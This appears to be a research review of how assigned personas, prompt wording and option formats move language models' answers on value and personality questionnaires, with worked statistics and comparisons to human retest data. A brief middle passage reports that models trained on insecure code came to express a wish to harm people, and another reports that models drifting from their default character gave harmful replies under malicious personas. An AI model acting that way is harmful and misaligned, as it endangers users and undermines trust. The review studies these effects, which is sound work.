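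To establish a persona shift, a researcher would want several values to move together in a direction that fits a recognisable character, and to move more than they do under paraphrases that suggest no character. The pattern in u should also recur with new items about the same values and with other texts of the same kind, such as a second gospel paragraph. Finally, the model should act in line with that character when it has to make a choice instead of rating a statement. A character with few strong priorities would have a low b, as would a model that has trouble with the format, and only the choice test could distinguish the two.

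Some of Kovač and colleagues' results meet the first requirement. Their questionnaire groups conformity, tradition and security as conservation values, and hedonism, stimulation and self-direction as openness to change. All three conservation values were higher after the gospel paragraph than after the heavy metal paragraph, with a d of 2.89 for tradition, and all three openness values were lower. This looks like a shift towards a more traditional perspective. It also suggests that the paragraphs were more related to values than the researchers intended.

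The change from chat to C++ fits a single character less well. Benevolence, universalism and self-direction fell sharply while power and achievement rose, which might suggest a more ruthless respondent. But conformity and tradition rose while security fell, and stimulation and hedonism rose while self-direction fell. Picking letters by position would also produce much of this pattern if the model's chat answers rated benevolence high and power low, as an assistant's probably would. The median correlation of 0.00 between the two profiles fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

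The effect of an assigned persona can serve as a comparison for the effect of unrelated context. Kovač and colleagues told 16 models to answer as someone who attached extreme importance to certain values, then measured how much higher those values scored on average than the others. With all scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the difference reached 0.68 for gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 on the PVQ and was close to 0 for several weaker models. If a gospel paragraph brings out a traditional persona, its effect should resemble a milder version of the effect of telling the model to value tradition.

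### Rank order and value profiles under assigned roles

*Stick to your Role!* (2024), a follow-up by Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, tested whether assigned personas keep their values when the conversation changes. It covered 21 models from six families, including Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5. The models played 60 characters from Tolkien's books and, in a separate experiment, 50 real people. Each persona had short conversations on five topics and answered the PVQ after each one.

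They measured two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability is the test-retest correlation across personas, with a different conversation topic each time. Ipsative stability is how consistently one persona orders its values. It is high if, for example, Gandalf ranks benevolence above tradition and tradition above power whatever the topic.

Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, released in 2023, was the most stable model with assigned personas. Its average rank-order correlation was 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. The human figures in the study were 0.57 for children across a two-year period and 0.66 for young adults across an eight-year period. The same model had an ipsative correlation of 0.84 without a persona.

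The difference became clearer in longer conversations. For Mixtral with the Tolkien characters, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 43, while ipsative stability stayed high. Both can happen if the characters' scores become similar. Suppose every character, even the villain Sauron, scores about 5 on benevolence, 4 on tradition and 2 on power after a long conversation. Each character's priorities are then the same after every topic, so ipsative stability is near 1. The remaining differences between characters are mostly noise, so their ranking on benevolence changes from topic to topic and rank-order stability is near 0.

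A further analysis in the follow-up confirmed that the characters drifted towards a similar profile. A researcher who reported only ipsative stability would therefore describe the personas as stable even as they lost their differences. The 60 Tolkien characters would then be poor substitutes for 60 different respondents.

The follow-up also tested behaviour in three tasks. In the first, a character chose how many of ten coins to give a beggar. In the second, the character found a lost bag and decided whether to steal it. In the third, a real-world persona planned how much time to spend on religious practice. The highest rank-order stability for any model was 0.31 for donations, 0.16 for stealing and 0.68 for religion.

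In the more stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence or universalism gave more coins, and those who scored higher on power or achievement gave fewer. The correlations were in the expected directions but below 0.3 in size, so a character's questionnaire answers only weakly predicted its behaviour. These models are old, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current ones.

*Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) extended the behavioural test to five open models. The researchers assigned personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political stance, and had each persona answer surveys, write essays and social media posts, and chat. GPT-4o classified the traits expressed in the texts. The researchers measured inconsistency as entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. When the persona specified the trait being measured, Qwen-2.5 32B scored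 0.18 for happiness, 0.21 for occupation, 0.25 for personality and 0.41 for political stance.

Consistency across tasks doesn't prove that the assigned persona caused it. Qwen expressed personality more consistently when the prompt assigned only an occupation (0.15) than when it assigned a personality (0.25). Reusens and colleagues found that models had trouble expressing socially undesirable traits such as antagonism and low conscientiousness. A model that is agreeable in every role will look consistent, so showing that a persona has an effect also requires answers that differ from those the model gives without it.

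Newer models can express different values when prompted to. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tested ten models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, on conflicts between values, using prompts with a perspective for, against or neutral towards a value. Seven models shifted in the expected order on all ten values, and the other three did so on nine. Unlike the music paragraphs, these prompts were meant to change the answers, so the results show that models can be steered.

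### One default character

The drift towards a similar profile fits a different view of the respondent, in which post-training, the stage where developers turn a base model into an assistant, gives the model one default character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out this view in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They agree with Andreas and Shanahan that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and hold that post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In their view, users mostly interact with this character.

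Researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models later expressed a wish to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common, but someone who secretly inserts security flaws may well be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the effect largely disappeared, because following such a request isn't a sign of malice. This suggests that training changes the model's picture of the Assistant's character as well as its behaviour on the task it was trained on.

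On this view, a model can give inconsistent answers while playing the same character. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They suspect that the model was trying to combine contradictory ideas about how the Assistant would respond, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions. If option order affects survey answers in a similar way, its effects are measurement error in a single respondent's answers.

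The default view also defines "the model's opinion" more clearly than an average over listed personas does. It would be the Assistant's mean answer, with no weight on the police officer or Sauron unless the study is about them. Averaging over paraphrases and option orders would still make sense, but contexts that bring out another character would belong in a separate analysis.

But this view is also hard to test, because researchers could attribute almost any inconsistent answer to a flawed portrayal of the Assistant. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how completely the view explains an assistant's behaviour. The Assistant may also be too vaguely defined to have an opinion on every survey item. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises the writer nostalgebraist's argument that post-training leaves the assistant an underspecified fictional character,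 and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. If so, the model could fill the gaps differently in different contexts without departing from the default persona.

The default and superposition views are partly about different stages of training. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* found that a base version of Qwen 2.5 already expressed different values in different contexts, as one would expect under the superposition view. The paper suggests that instruction tuning later adjusts this ability. The views differ on how firmly post-training holds a model to one set of values.

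### Measuring the persona without the answers

If researchers could measure a persona shift inside the model, they wouldn't have to infer it from the survey answers it is supposed to explain. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed a measure that partly does this. They tested three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using the models' activations, which are the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text.

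They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under five different prompts, for 1,200 responses. They dropped responses that didn't express the role, averaged the activations over the rest, and did the same for the model's default responses. The axis is the difference between two averages:

v = (average activations as the default Assistant) − (average activations across the roles)

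To locate a new response, they project its activations h onto this direction using the dot product ⟨h, v⟩. A high value means the model is close to its default character. The calculation doesn't use the model's survey answers, so a researcher could check whether a context moves the model along the axis before looking at how it affects the model's values.

In simulated conversations, all three models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next response lay on the axis. If GPT-3.5 worked similarly, this would cast doubt on persona drift as the explanation for the shifts after conversations about chess or grammar, because those are ordinary assistant tasks and the latest message was always a questionnaire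 item.

The axis shows how far the model is from the Assistant but not which character it has become. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gives more harmful responses. They needed 4 to 19 dimensions to capture 70% of the variance between roles, so a survey study would have to use several dimensions. Content and syntax also affect activations, so C++ code might move the projection without changing the persona. Researchers would need to compare such a change with the effect of paraphrases and shuffled options.

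Lu and colleagues average activations over the whole response, but a survey answer may be a single letter, and its activations partly reflect which letter the model picked. Reading the activations just before the answer would make the measure more independent of that choice. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which researchers don't have for GPT-3.5 or most other commercial models.

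An assigned persona may not replace the Assistant entirely. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studied a Gemma model with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that researchers can often interpret. Four role-play personas kept a substantial core of the features associated with the Assistant, while characters in stories lacked it. A model that answers a survey as a police officer may therefore keep some of the Assistant's traits. If so, 20 personas from one model would be more alike than 20 separate people.

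How closely a model keeps to a persona may also depend on where the prompt describes it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents whose persona remains in the conversation but is no longer in the system-level instructions. It tests separately whether an agent that seems to return to character in conversation has actually resumed the persona. Survey answers in the persona's voice likewise do not establish whether the model has resumed it.

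Lu and colleagues also developed an intervention that could test the cause of a value shift. If a model's projection falls below a chosen threshold τ, they raise it back to τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If v has length 1 and the threshold is 5, this adds 3v to activations with a projection of 2 and leaves those with a projection of 6 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, the method cut harmful responses to prompts with malicious personas by nearly 60% without reducing performance on the tests of ability.

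A researcher could repeat the value questionnaires with this intervention. If a context changes the answers by moving the model away from the Assistant, holding the projection in place should remove most of the change. The change should largely remain if it comes from option order or trouble with the format. A remaining change could also come from a persona shift in another direction, so this test would work best alongside new questionnaire items and behavioural tasks.

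## Persona effects measured against prompt effects in one design

A half-point shift in a model's answers after a change of answer format is hard to interpret without knowing how far a change of persona would move them. Schwager and colleagues varied both in one experiment. They decided beforehand that the questionnaire should measure the persona, and that any effect of four other parts of the prompt would be an artifact of the measuring instrument. In generalizability theory, the persona is the object of measurement and the other parts are facets. Counting every prompt variant as a respondent would have mixed the persona's effect with the effects of the other four parts.

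### Five personas and 3,125 prompts per item

The five personas came from Nemotron, a collection of synthetic biographies of Americans. One is Antonia Crockett, a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography and yoga and sometimes puts off reviewing her finances. Schwager and colleagues used five versions of each of the other components:

| Component | Examples of its versions |
|---|---|
| Persona wording | The same biography in other words and another order |
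| Task instruction | Rate how much the statement applies to you; say how accurately it describes you |
| Item wording | "Is talkative"; "Has a lot to say"; "Is often chatting" |
| Option symbol | 1–5; I–V; A–E; a–e; x1–x5 |

All combinations together give 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each persona and item, or 3,125 for each item across the five personas. The items came from the 44-item BFI and the Short Dark Triad (SD3), which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The 13 models came from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and Gemma families and had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

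Schwager and colleagues read option probabilities instead of sampling answers, so any difference between two answer distributions comes from the prompt text, not from sampling noise. But they never reversed the order of the options. Option order changed more answers than rewording did in the TRAIT tests, so Schwager and colleagues probably left a large artifact unmeasured.

Most of the models put 10% to 15% of their probability on tokens that were not among the options, and two Ministral models put more than 30% there. The researchers rescaled the options' probabilities to add up to 1. The probability on other tokens doesn't explain the artifacts, because Qwen3-8B put almost none there and its answers still moved about as much as those of similar models.

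### How far the answers moved

The measure is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which also served to compare models with the American public in the opinion poll studies. On a five-point scale, it is easiest to calculate from cumulative probabilities:

W₁ = |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + |F₃ − G₃| + |F₄ − G₄|

Fₖ is the probability of an answer of k or lower under one prompt, and Gₖ is the same probability under the other. Suppose Antonia rates "Is talkative" with numbered and then with lettered options:

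| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Letters | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Numbers, cumulative | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Letters, cumulative | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

The differences add up to a distance of 0.65 scale steps. The mean also falls by 0.65, from 3.65 to 3.00, but the distance can be larger than the change in the mean. If one prompt puts all the probability on 3 and another splits it evenly between 1 and 5, both means are 3 and the distance is 2. So a prompt that only makes a model more or less certain also counts as a displacement.

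The distance on the BFI, averaged over pairs of prompts for the same persona and item, ranged from 0.50 for Ministral-3-3B to 1.05 for Qwen3-0.6B. The range was almost the same on the SD3. Answers from larger Llama and Qwen models generally varied less between prompts than answers from the smallest ones, but the larger Ministral and Gemma models varied more than the smaller ones.

Varying one component at a time showed that changing the instructions or option symbols usually shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item. The instruction had the largest effect in Qwen models, and the symbols had the largest effect in Llama models. Llama-3.2-1B's answers hardly changed with some components, but Schwager and colleagues attribute this to a failure to process them, so a very small effect isn't necessarily a good sign.

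Calling a prompt effect an "artifact" assumes that the versions of a component mean the same thing. That is clearly true of the symbols but less clearly true of the instructions. One instruction tells the model to respond "in a way that matches your description", and the others printed in the paper don't. A model that relies more on the biography under that instruction is arguably following a different request. Another instruction gives liking to spend time with others as an example, which could affect answers about extraversion.

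The persona rewordings have a similar problem. One version of Antonia has "financial struggles", while the original only puts off some paperwork. A person with money troubles might worry more, so a higher neuroticism score would be a persona shift that the design counts as an artifact. Since rewording the persona had little effect in most models, this probably changes the totals only slightly.

### What the artifact share includes

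To compare the components, Schwager and colleagues split up the squared distances between all N = 3,125 prompts for an item. The total variation is

SS = (1/N) × sum of squared distances over all pairs of prompts

They then do the same calculation within each group of prompts that share one version of a component, such as the same persona, and add up the groups. If this within-group sum is much smaller than the total, the component explains a lot:

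R² = (SS − within-group sum)/SS

Take two personas and two instructions, and suppose the four answer distributions have the same shape but different means:

| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Persona B | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The squared distances over the six pairs add up to 5, and dividing by 4 gives a total of 1.25. Each persona has one pair, 1 point apart, which contributes 1²/2 = 0.5, so the within-group sum for the two personas is 1.0. The persona therefore explains (1.25 − 1.0)/1.25 = 20% of the variation, and the same calculation gives 80% for the instruction. The instruction's share is four times as large because it moves answers twice as far as the persona and the distances are squared.

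The artifact share of explained variation is

artifact share = (sum of R² for the four artifacts)/(sum of R² for the four artifacts + R² for the persona)

If the instruction is counted as the only artifact, the artifact share in the example is 80%. In the set of 2,000 answers, the artifact share for wording and option order would be (0.10 + 0.06)/(0.10 + 0.06 + 0.40) = 29%.

In most of the 13 models, the artifacts explained more than the persona did on most BFI items. The persona's share grew with model size, but even at 14 billion parameters the artifact share exceeded 50% on some items. On the SD3, the median item had an artifact share between 80% and 100% in most models. Schwager and colleagues conclude that none of the models was robust enough for the tests they ran.

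The artifact share compares four components with one, the persona, so it exceeds 50% even if each artifact explains just over a quarter as much as the persona does. The combined figure is useful for comparing two studies that differ in all four components, but a researcher who changes only the option symbols needs the figure for symbols.

The share also leaves out interactions. If instruction 2 lowered persona B from 3.0 to 2.0 and raised persona A from 2.0 to 3.0, neither the persona nor the instruction would have an average effect, even though the instruction reversed the order of the personas. Schwager and colleagues report that a large part of the variation remained unexplained for this reason. If the five components together explain 40% of the variation, an artifact share of 60% means that the artifacts explain 24% of all variation and the persona explains 16%.

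Prompt effects that are the same for every persona cancel out when the researcher compares personas within one prompt form. A high artifact share is therefore mainly a problem for estimating Antonia's position on the scale, or for comparing her with a persona from a study that used other symbols. Interactions between persona and prompt could change the ranking of personas within one study, and the partition doesn't measure them separately.

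Schwager and colleagues suggest removing the artifacts by averaging a persona's answer distributions over all 625 prompts, then comparing the average with people's answers. They haven't tested this. The average would also include any versions that describe a slightly different Antonia.

### Question order and larger models

Tosato and colleagues supplied the item paraphrases for these prompts and inspired one of the instructions. Their study of question order was revised in March 2026 and includes more than 2 million responses. The abstract gives 25 open models, but the methods section lists 29, including two Claude models used only in a test of reasoning. The size comparisons cover 23 models, only four of which have more than 50 billion parameters.

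For each question, Tosato and colleagues calculated the SD of a model's answers over 250 random question orders or 100 paraphrases. Larger models varied less, but the SD was still above 0.3 on a five-point scale in models with more than 400 billion parameters. The temperature was 0, so ordinary sampling noise could not have caused this variation. An SD of 0.3 is a variance of 0.09, close to the 0.10 for wording in the invented data.

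Larger models also gave more extreme answers, with higher scores on agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower ones on the dark traits. Tosato and colleagues point out that this alone could reduce the variation, since a score near the end of the scale has less room to vary. The lower SD is therefore only weak evidence that large models have steadier characters.

Question order can matter only if the earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation, because shuffling questions asked in fresh contexts at temperature 0 leaves every prompt unchanged. The order effect therefore comes from the model's own conversation history, as do the differences between simulated participants who saw their earlier ratings. Keeping the history made answers more consistent in the four largest models and much less consistent in the smaller ones.

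The published version also changes two results cited earlier from the first version. The first version's abstract gave 20% as the largest shift from reordering, not the average, while the published abstract says only that reordering can cause large shifts. In the published version, the difference between paraphrasing and reordering was not significant in models below 50 billion parameters.

The personas changed the scores as well as how much the answers varied. The teacher persona scored lower than the default assistant on undesirable traits and higher on desirable ones, while the antisocial and schizophrenic personas did the opposite. But Tosato and colleagues didn't divide the variance between personas and prompts, so an SD of 0.3 could be small or large compared with the differences between their personas.

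In the reasoning test, models that wrote out their reasoning gave more variable answers, although most of them put more probability on the answer they chose. The reasoning in each run seems to make the model confident in one option, but that option changes between runs. Reading option probabilities after a single piece of reasoning would therefore miss most of the variation. Schwager and colleagues switched reasoning off, so their artifact shares don't cover models that reason before answering.

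### Clinical personas that hardly vary

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite of artifact dominance. They had seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and added a control condition with no persona. Each model described a typical workday and completed a 12-item self-report scale scored from 0 to 36. They used the providers' default settings and ran most combinations 50 times, for a total of 3,473 conversations.

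| Persona | Mean self-report | SD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 4.45 |
| Low | 1.2 | 1.51 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 3.99 |
| High | 29.0 | 2.59 |

The persona explained 92.3% of the variance in self-reports, the wording of the persona prompt 0.5% and the model 0.3%. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues use the remaining 6.8% to judge stability between conversations.

Wording affected the scores, even though it accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in the full data. The researchers described each persona in three ways: in sentences with adverbs of frequency, as ratings on a seven-point scale, and in a paraphrase. The moderate persona averaged 21.1 with the sentences, 19.3 with the paraphrase and 15.1 with the ratings. These differences account for about 40% of the variance within that persona, but their share of the total is small because the low and high personas are nearly 28 points apart.

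For the high persona, the ratings produced the highest scores instead of the lowest. The statistical model had no term for this interaction between persona and wording, so the variance it caused was counted in the 6.8%, which therefore overstates the noise between identical runs. The ratings may also describe a somewhat different person, since a middling number can suggest milder symptoms than the adverb it replaces.

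A second experiment measured stability within a conversation. Models talked to a neutral partner for 18 turns and completed the scale after turns 6, 12 and 18. Adding the conversation and the turn as sources of variance gave these shares:

| Source | Self-report | Observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 90.8% | 80.3% |
| Conversation | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Turn | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Model | 0.4% | 4.0% |
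| Prompt wording | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Residual | 2.6% | 6.9% |

The observers were three language models that read the conversations without seeing the persona prompts. Between turns 6 and 18, the high persona's self-report barely changed, from 28.2 to 28.4, but its observer rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The moderate persona's observer rating fell from 13.2 to 10.8. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the conversations may have drifted away from symptoms, or that the observers may have judged longer texts differently, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the model was dropping the persona.

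The self-reports were also easier to keep stable, because the model could still use the persona description, which the researchers had based on diagnostic criteria for ADHD, and the questionnaire asked about the same symptoms. Stable answers may show that the model reads its description consistently, while the observer ratings depend on whether it acts on that description. A study that used only self-reports would have found no change.

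*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) reports similar stability between conversations. The SD of a persona's questionnaire scores averaged 2% to 4% of the mean in five of six models, and 30% of the combinations of item and condition had the same score in all 50 runs. However, scores rose over a conversation of nine neutral exchanges in four of five models. The personas' scores also exceeded the published scores of the patients they represented, so repeatable scores are not necessarily accurate.

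### Personas in travel preferences

Personas had much less influence in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, October 2026). This group, which is not the one that tested personality under 2,500 prompt settings, asked nine open models to state the probability that a traveller would fly to each of 300 American airports. The main experiments used 20 personas, one for each combination of five age groups and four levels of education.

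The researchers then calculated ICCs for four summaries of each distribution:

| Summary | Persona | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Entropy | −0.40 | 0.17 |
| Total of the five highest | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Number of airports | −0.31 | 0.46 |

An estimated ICC can be negative when group averages are closer together than expected from the spread within the groups. Persona explained no systematic variance on three of the four summaries.

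All four summaries describe the shape of a distribution, not which airports are in it. If a student's most likely destination were Miami, at 20%, and a retired person's were Denver, also at 20%, the highest probability would be 0.20 for both. The ICC could be 0 even if no two personas wanted to go to the same place.

Taking the airports into account changes the result. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no option in common. In the study's main model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, it averaged 0.33 between age groups and 0.26 between levels of education. Between Llama models of different sizes it was 0.36 to 0.50, and for the two larger models it was not clearly different from the divergence between age groups.

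Repeating the same prompt also produced different answers, with an average divergence of 0.17 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.48 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's answers varied between repeats about as much as they differed from the larger models' answers (0.47 and 0.50). Huang, Diggans and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt, but much of the apparent difference between the smallest model and the larger ones may be sampling noise.

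### Why the shares don't carry over

Here is how three of the studies compare:

| Study | Personas | Measure | Effect of persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwager and colleagues | Five everyday biographies | Personality | Often less than the artifacts together |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | None, or low to high ADHD symptoms | ADHD symptoms | 92.3% of variance |
| Huang, Diggans and colleagues | 20 combinations of age and education | Shape of travel preferences | ICC from −0.40 to 0.16 |

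The studies used different models and different statistics. Even with the same model and statistic, the share attributed to persona depends on how different the chosen personas are from one another and how different the chosen wordings are. The studies therefore don't show that persona accounts for 92% in language models generally, or that language models respond mostly to formatting.

Suppose answers vary only with persona and prompt form, with variances of 0.10 and 0.15. The prompt form then has a share of 0.15/0.25 = 60%. Now the researcher replaces the personas with others whose means lie 1.41 times as far from the overall average. This doubles the persona variance to 0.20:

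| Persona variance | Prompt variance | Share due to prompt | SD due to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 60% | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 43% | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 60% | 0.55 |

The artifact no longer dominates in the second row, although the model reacts to prompts exactly as before. In the last row, the researcher also uses more unusual wordings, which doubles the prompt variance and brings the share back to 60%.

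The same effect appears in the ADHD data. These shares follow from the means and SDs in the first experiment if each condition has equal weight. Differences between models, wordings and runs all fall under "everything else".

| Conditions included | Share due to persona |
|---|---|
| Low, moderate and high | 94% |
| Moderate and high | 71% |
| No persona and moderate | 17% |

Leaving out the low persona makes the models look much less faithful to their roles, even though their answers are the same. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues chose personas to span the whole range of symptoms. This is a good way to check that a model responds to a persona at all, but it reveals little about how well a questionnaire would separate people with similar symptoms.

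How well the personas fit the questionnaire also matters. Schwager and colleagues gave the same five personas both the BFI and the SD3, and the artifact share was higher on the SD3. They suspect that the biographies contain too little information about dark traits. Antonia's love of photography, for example, gives a model some reason to rate her as artistic but almost none to rate her as manipulative. They acknowledge that the limited information may have made the artifacts look more dominant on both questionnaires.

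With only five personas, the persona variance is also hard to estimate. If the five are a random sample from a larger, normally distributed set, the 95% interval for the variance runs from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. An estimate of 0.10 could come from a true variance as low as 0.04 or as high as 0.8. If the prompt variance is 0.15, the prompt's share of the two variances combined would be 79% at the low end and 16% at the high end. Running more items or more models with the same personas doesn't narrow that range.

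The variances are more useful to other researchers than the shares. In the first two rows of the invented example, a score from one prompt form has a standard error of 0.39, whichever personas the study used. Averaging over five forms reduces it to 0.17. Another researcher could compare that error with the gap between their own personas if they use the same model and scale and choose prompts from a similar range.

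## What test-retest figures compare in people, simulated people and models

People also change their survey answers when they are asked again, so a human retest figure makes a language model's easier to judge. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, calculated a human figure from Twin-2K-500, a public data set in which 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions over four waves. The last wave repeated some of the earlier questions after a median of about four weeks. Ahn and colleagues used 49 of the repeated items and converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 100. Each person had answered 37 of the 49, because some items belonged to experiments that showed different people different versions.

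The retest correlation was 0.612 (95% interval 0.602 to 0.623) after the average answer to each item was subtracted from everyone's answers to it. Without this subtraction, items that nearly everyone rates highly would raise the correlation even if there were no stable differences between people. The calculation used 76,146 pairs of a person and an item, each with one answer to the same question on each occasion.

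### Stable differences on particular questions

Ahn and colleagues describe each answer as a sum of effects:

answer = overall mean + item + person + person-by-item + person-by-occasion + item-by-occasion + transient error

Suppose the average answer to a question about respect for authority is 50. One woman answers most questions 5 points above average and this one another 20 points higher, so her stable answer is 75. If temporary influences add 8 points the first time she is asked and subtract 6 the second time, she answers 83 and then 69.

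Subtracting the item averages removes the effects that everyone shares. The remaining four have these variances:

| Effect | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person (stable) | 43.45 | 6.42% |
| Person-by-item (stable) | 370.68 | 54.78% |
| Person-by-occasion | 8.67 | 1.28% |
| Transient error | 253.87 | 37.52% |

The retest correlation is the stable share of the total:

r = (43.45 + 370.68)/(43.45 + 370.68 + 8.67 + 253.87) = 0.612

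As in the set of 2,000 answers, all four effects add to the variance, but only those that persist across both occasions add to the covariance.

The person effect is a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. It isn't a personality trait, because the items range from policy opinions to questions from experiments, and it would include a habit of choosing high numbers. The person-by-item effect is about 8.5 times as large, so most of what is stable about people's answers is how they respond to particular questions, including any stable reaction to their wording.

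Averaging each person's answers over 37 items shrinks the person-by-item variance to 370.68/37 = 10.0 and the transient variance to 6.9, but leaves the other two variances the same. People's averages on the two occasions would then correlate at about 0.77, or at 0.63 if the second questionnaire had 37 new items.

Ahn and colleagues call the unstable part noise, but over four weeks it can include real changes of mind. Such changes can't explain differences between a language model's answers in fresh conversations on the same day.

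### Simulated people and their human counterparts

Toubia and co-authors, who published Twin-2K-500, also tested simulated versions of the participants. In the setup that Ahn and colleagues mainly analysed, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, received a persona with one person's demographics, personality measures, test results and economic preferences, and predicted that person's answers. None of the personas contained the person's earlier answers to the 49 repeated items.

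Ahn and colleagues measured how much of each stable part the predictions recovered. In simplified form, the calculation is

recovery = covariance² / (variance of the predictions × stable human variance)

They applied it separately to the person and person-by-item effects. Recovery is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with people's stable differences, and 0 if the two are unrelated. They also used each person's own earlier answers as predictions of the later ones:

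| Prediction | Person effect recovered | Person-by-item effect recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini with a persona | 31.6% | 10.2% |
| The person's earlier answer | 87.7% | 57.8% |

An earlier answer recovers only part of the person-by-item effect because it contains its own transient error. Given the variances above, it should recover 370.68/(370.68 + 253.87) = 59% of the effect, close to the estimate of 57.8%. The average of two earlier answers with independent errors would recover about 74%.

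GPT-4.1-mini's low figure is harder to explain by noise. If transient error is unrelated to the predictions, a perfect predictor could explain 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations from the item averages. The model explained 5.3%, or about 9% of that maximum.

Repeating the model's answers would not reveal this shortfall. At temperature 0, a persona returns nearly the same answer each time, so its retest correlation is close to 1 whether or not it resembles the person it represents. Ahn and colleagues also analysed temperature-0 predictions by the larger GPT-4.1 for people from the same pool who took part in the Megastudy, a collection of new studies. These predictions explained only 4.4% of the variance in individual deviations.

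### Good averages with poor individual predictions

In the Megastudy, the average prediction for an item correlated at 0.774 with the average human answer. An invented example shows how predictions can match averages this well without distinguishing between people:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 10 |
| Ben | 80 | 20 |
| Carla | 70 | 30 |
| Prediction for everyone | 80 | 20 |

The predictions match both item averages exactly. Across all six answers, they are off by 6.7 points on average and correlate with the answers at 0.96. But each item's prediction is the same for all three people, so the predictions contain no information about who will give a higher answer. The high correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two items.

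Ahn and colleagues tested whether real simulations do better than this. For each item, they predicted every person's answer from the average of other people's answers, with no information about the person. They compared these predictions with published or reproduced model predictions in four data sets. Accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 100, but its definition varies between data sets, so only the figures within a row are comparable:

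| Data set | Model | Model's accuracy | Item average's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 |
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 |
| US election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science studies | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.36 | 73.30 |

The item average had the highest accuracy in every comparison, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a model has captured individuals. The item average isn't a practical replacement for a model, though, because calculating it requires human answers to the same question.

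Dividing a model's accuracy by human retest accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Ahn and colleagues cite Joon Sung Park and co-authors, whose simulated people reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. That study didn't report how well item averages would have done. In Twin-2K-500, people reproduced their own answers with an accuracy of 81.63. The model reached 89.0% of that human retest accuracy, and the item averages reached 92.6%.

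The personas did have some effect. When the researchers randomly reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the explained variance fell from 4.4% to at most 0.036%. More detailed personas also helped. GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.10% of the variance with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record of earlier surveys.

The predictions probably also depend on what the persona covers. On ten questions about support for policies, they recovered person-by-item differences that accounted for 13.4% of the variance in people's deviations. On 29 items outside the policy task, they recovered 0.4%, although the stable person-by-item part was almost as large (49.7% of the variance, compared with 55.7%). The personas may have lacked relevant information about those items, or the model may have failed to use it. A simple regression on the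 same records explained 15.4% of the variance in Twin-2K-500, compared with the model's 5.3%, but the regression had learned from other participants' answers to the same items, which the model was not given.

In the Megastudy, training GPT-4.1 on human answers made the spread of its predictions more realistic but its individual predictions worse. The typical SD of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human SD, while the person-by-item differences it recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance. A researcher who compared only the spread would conclude that the simulated respondents had improved.

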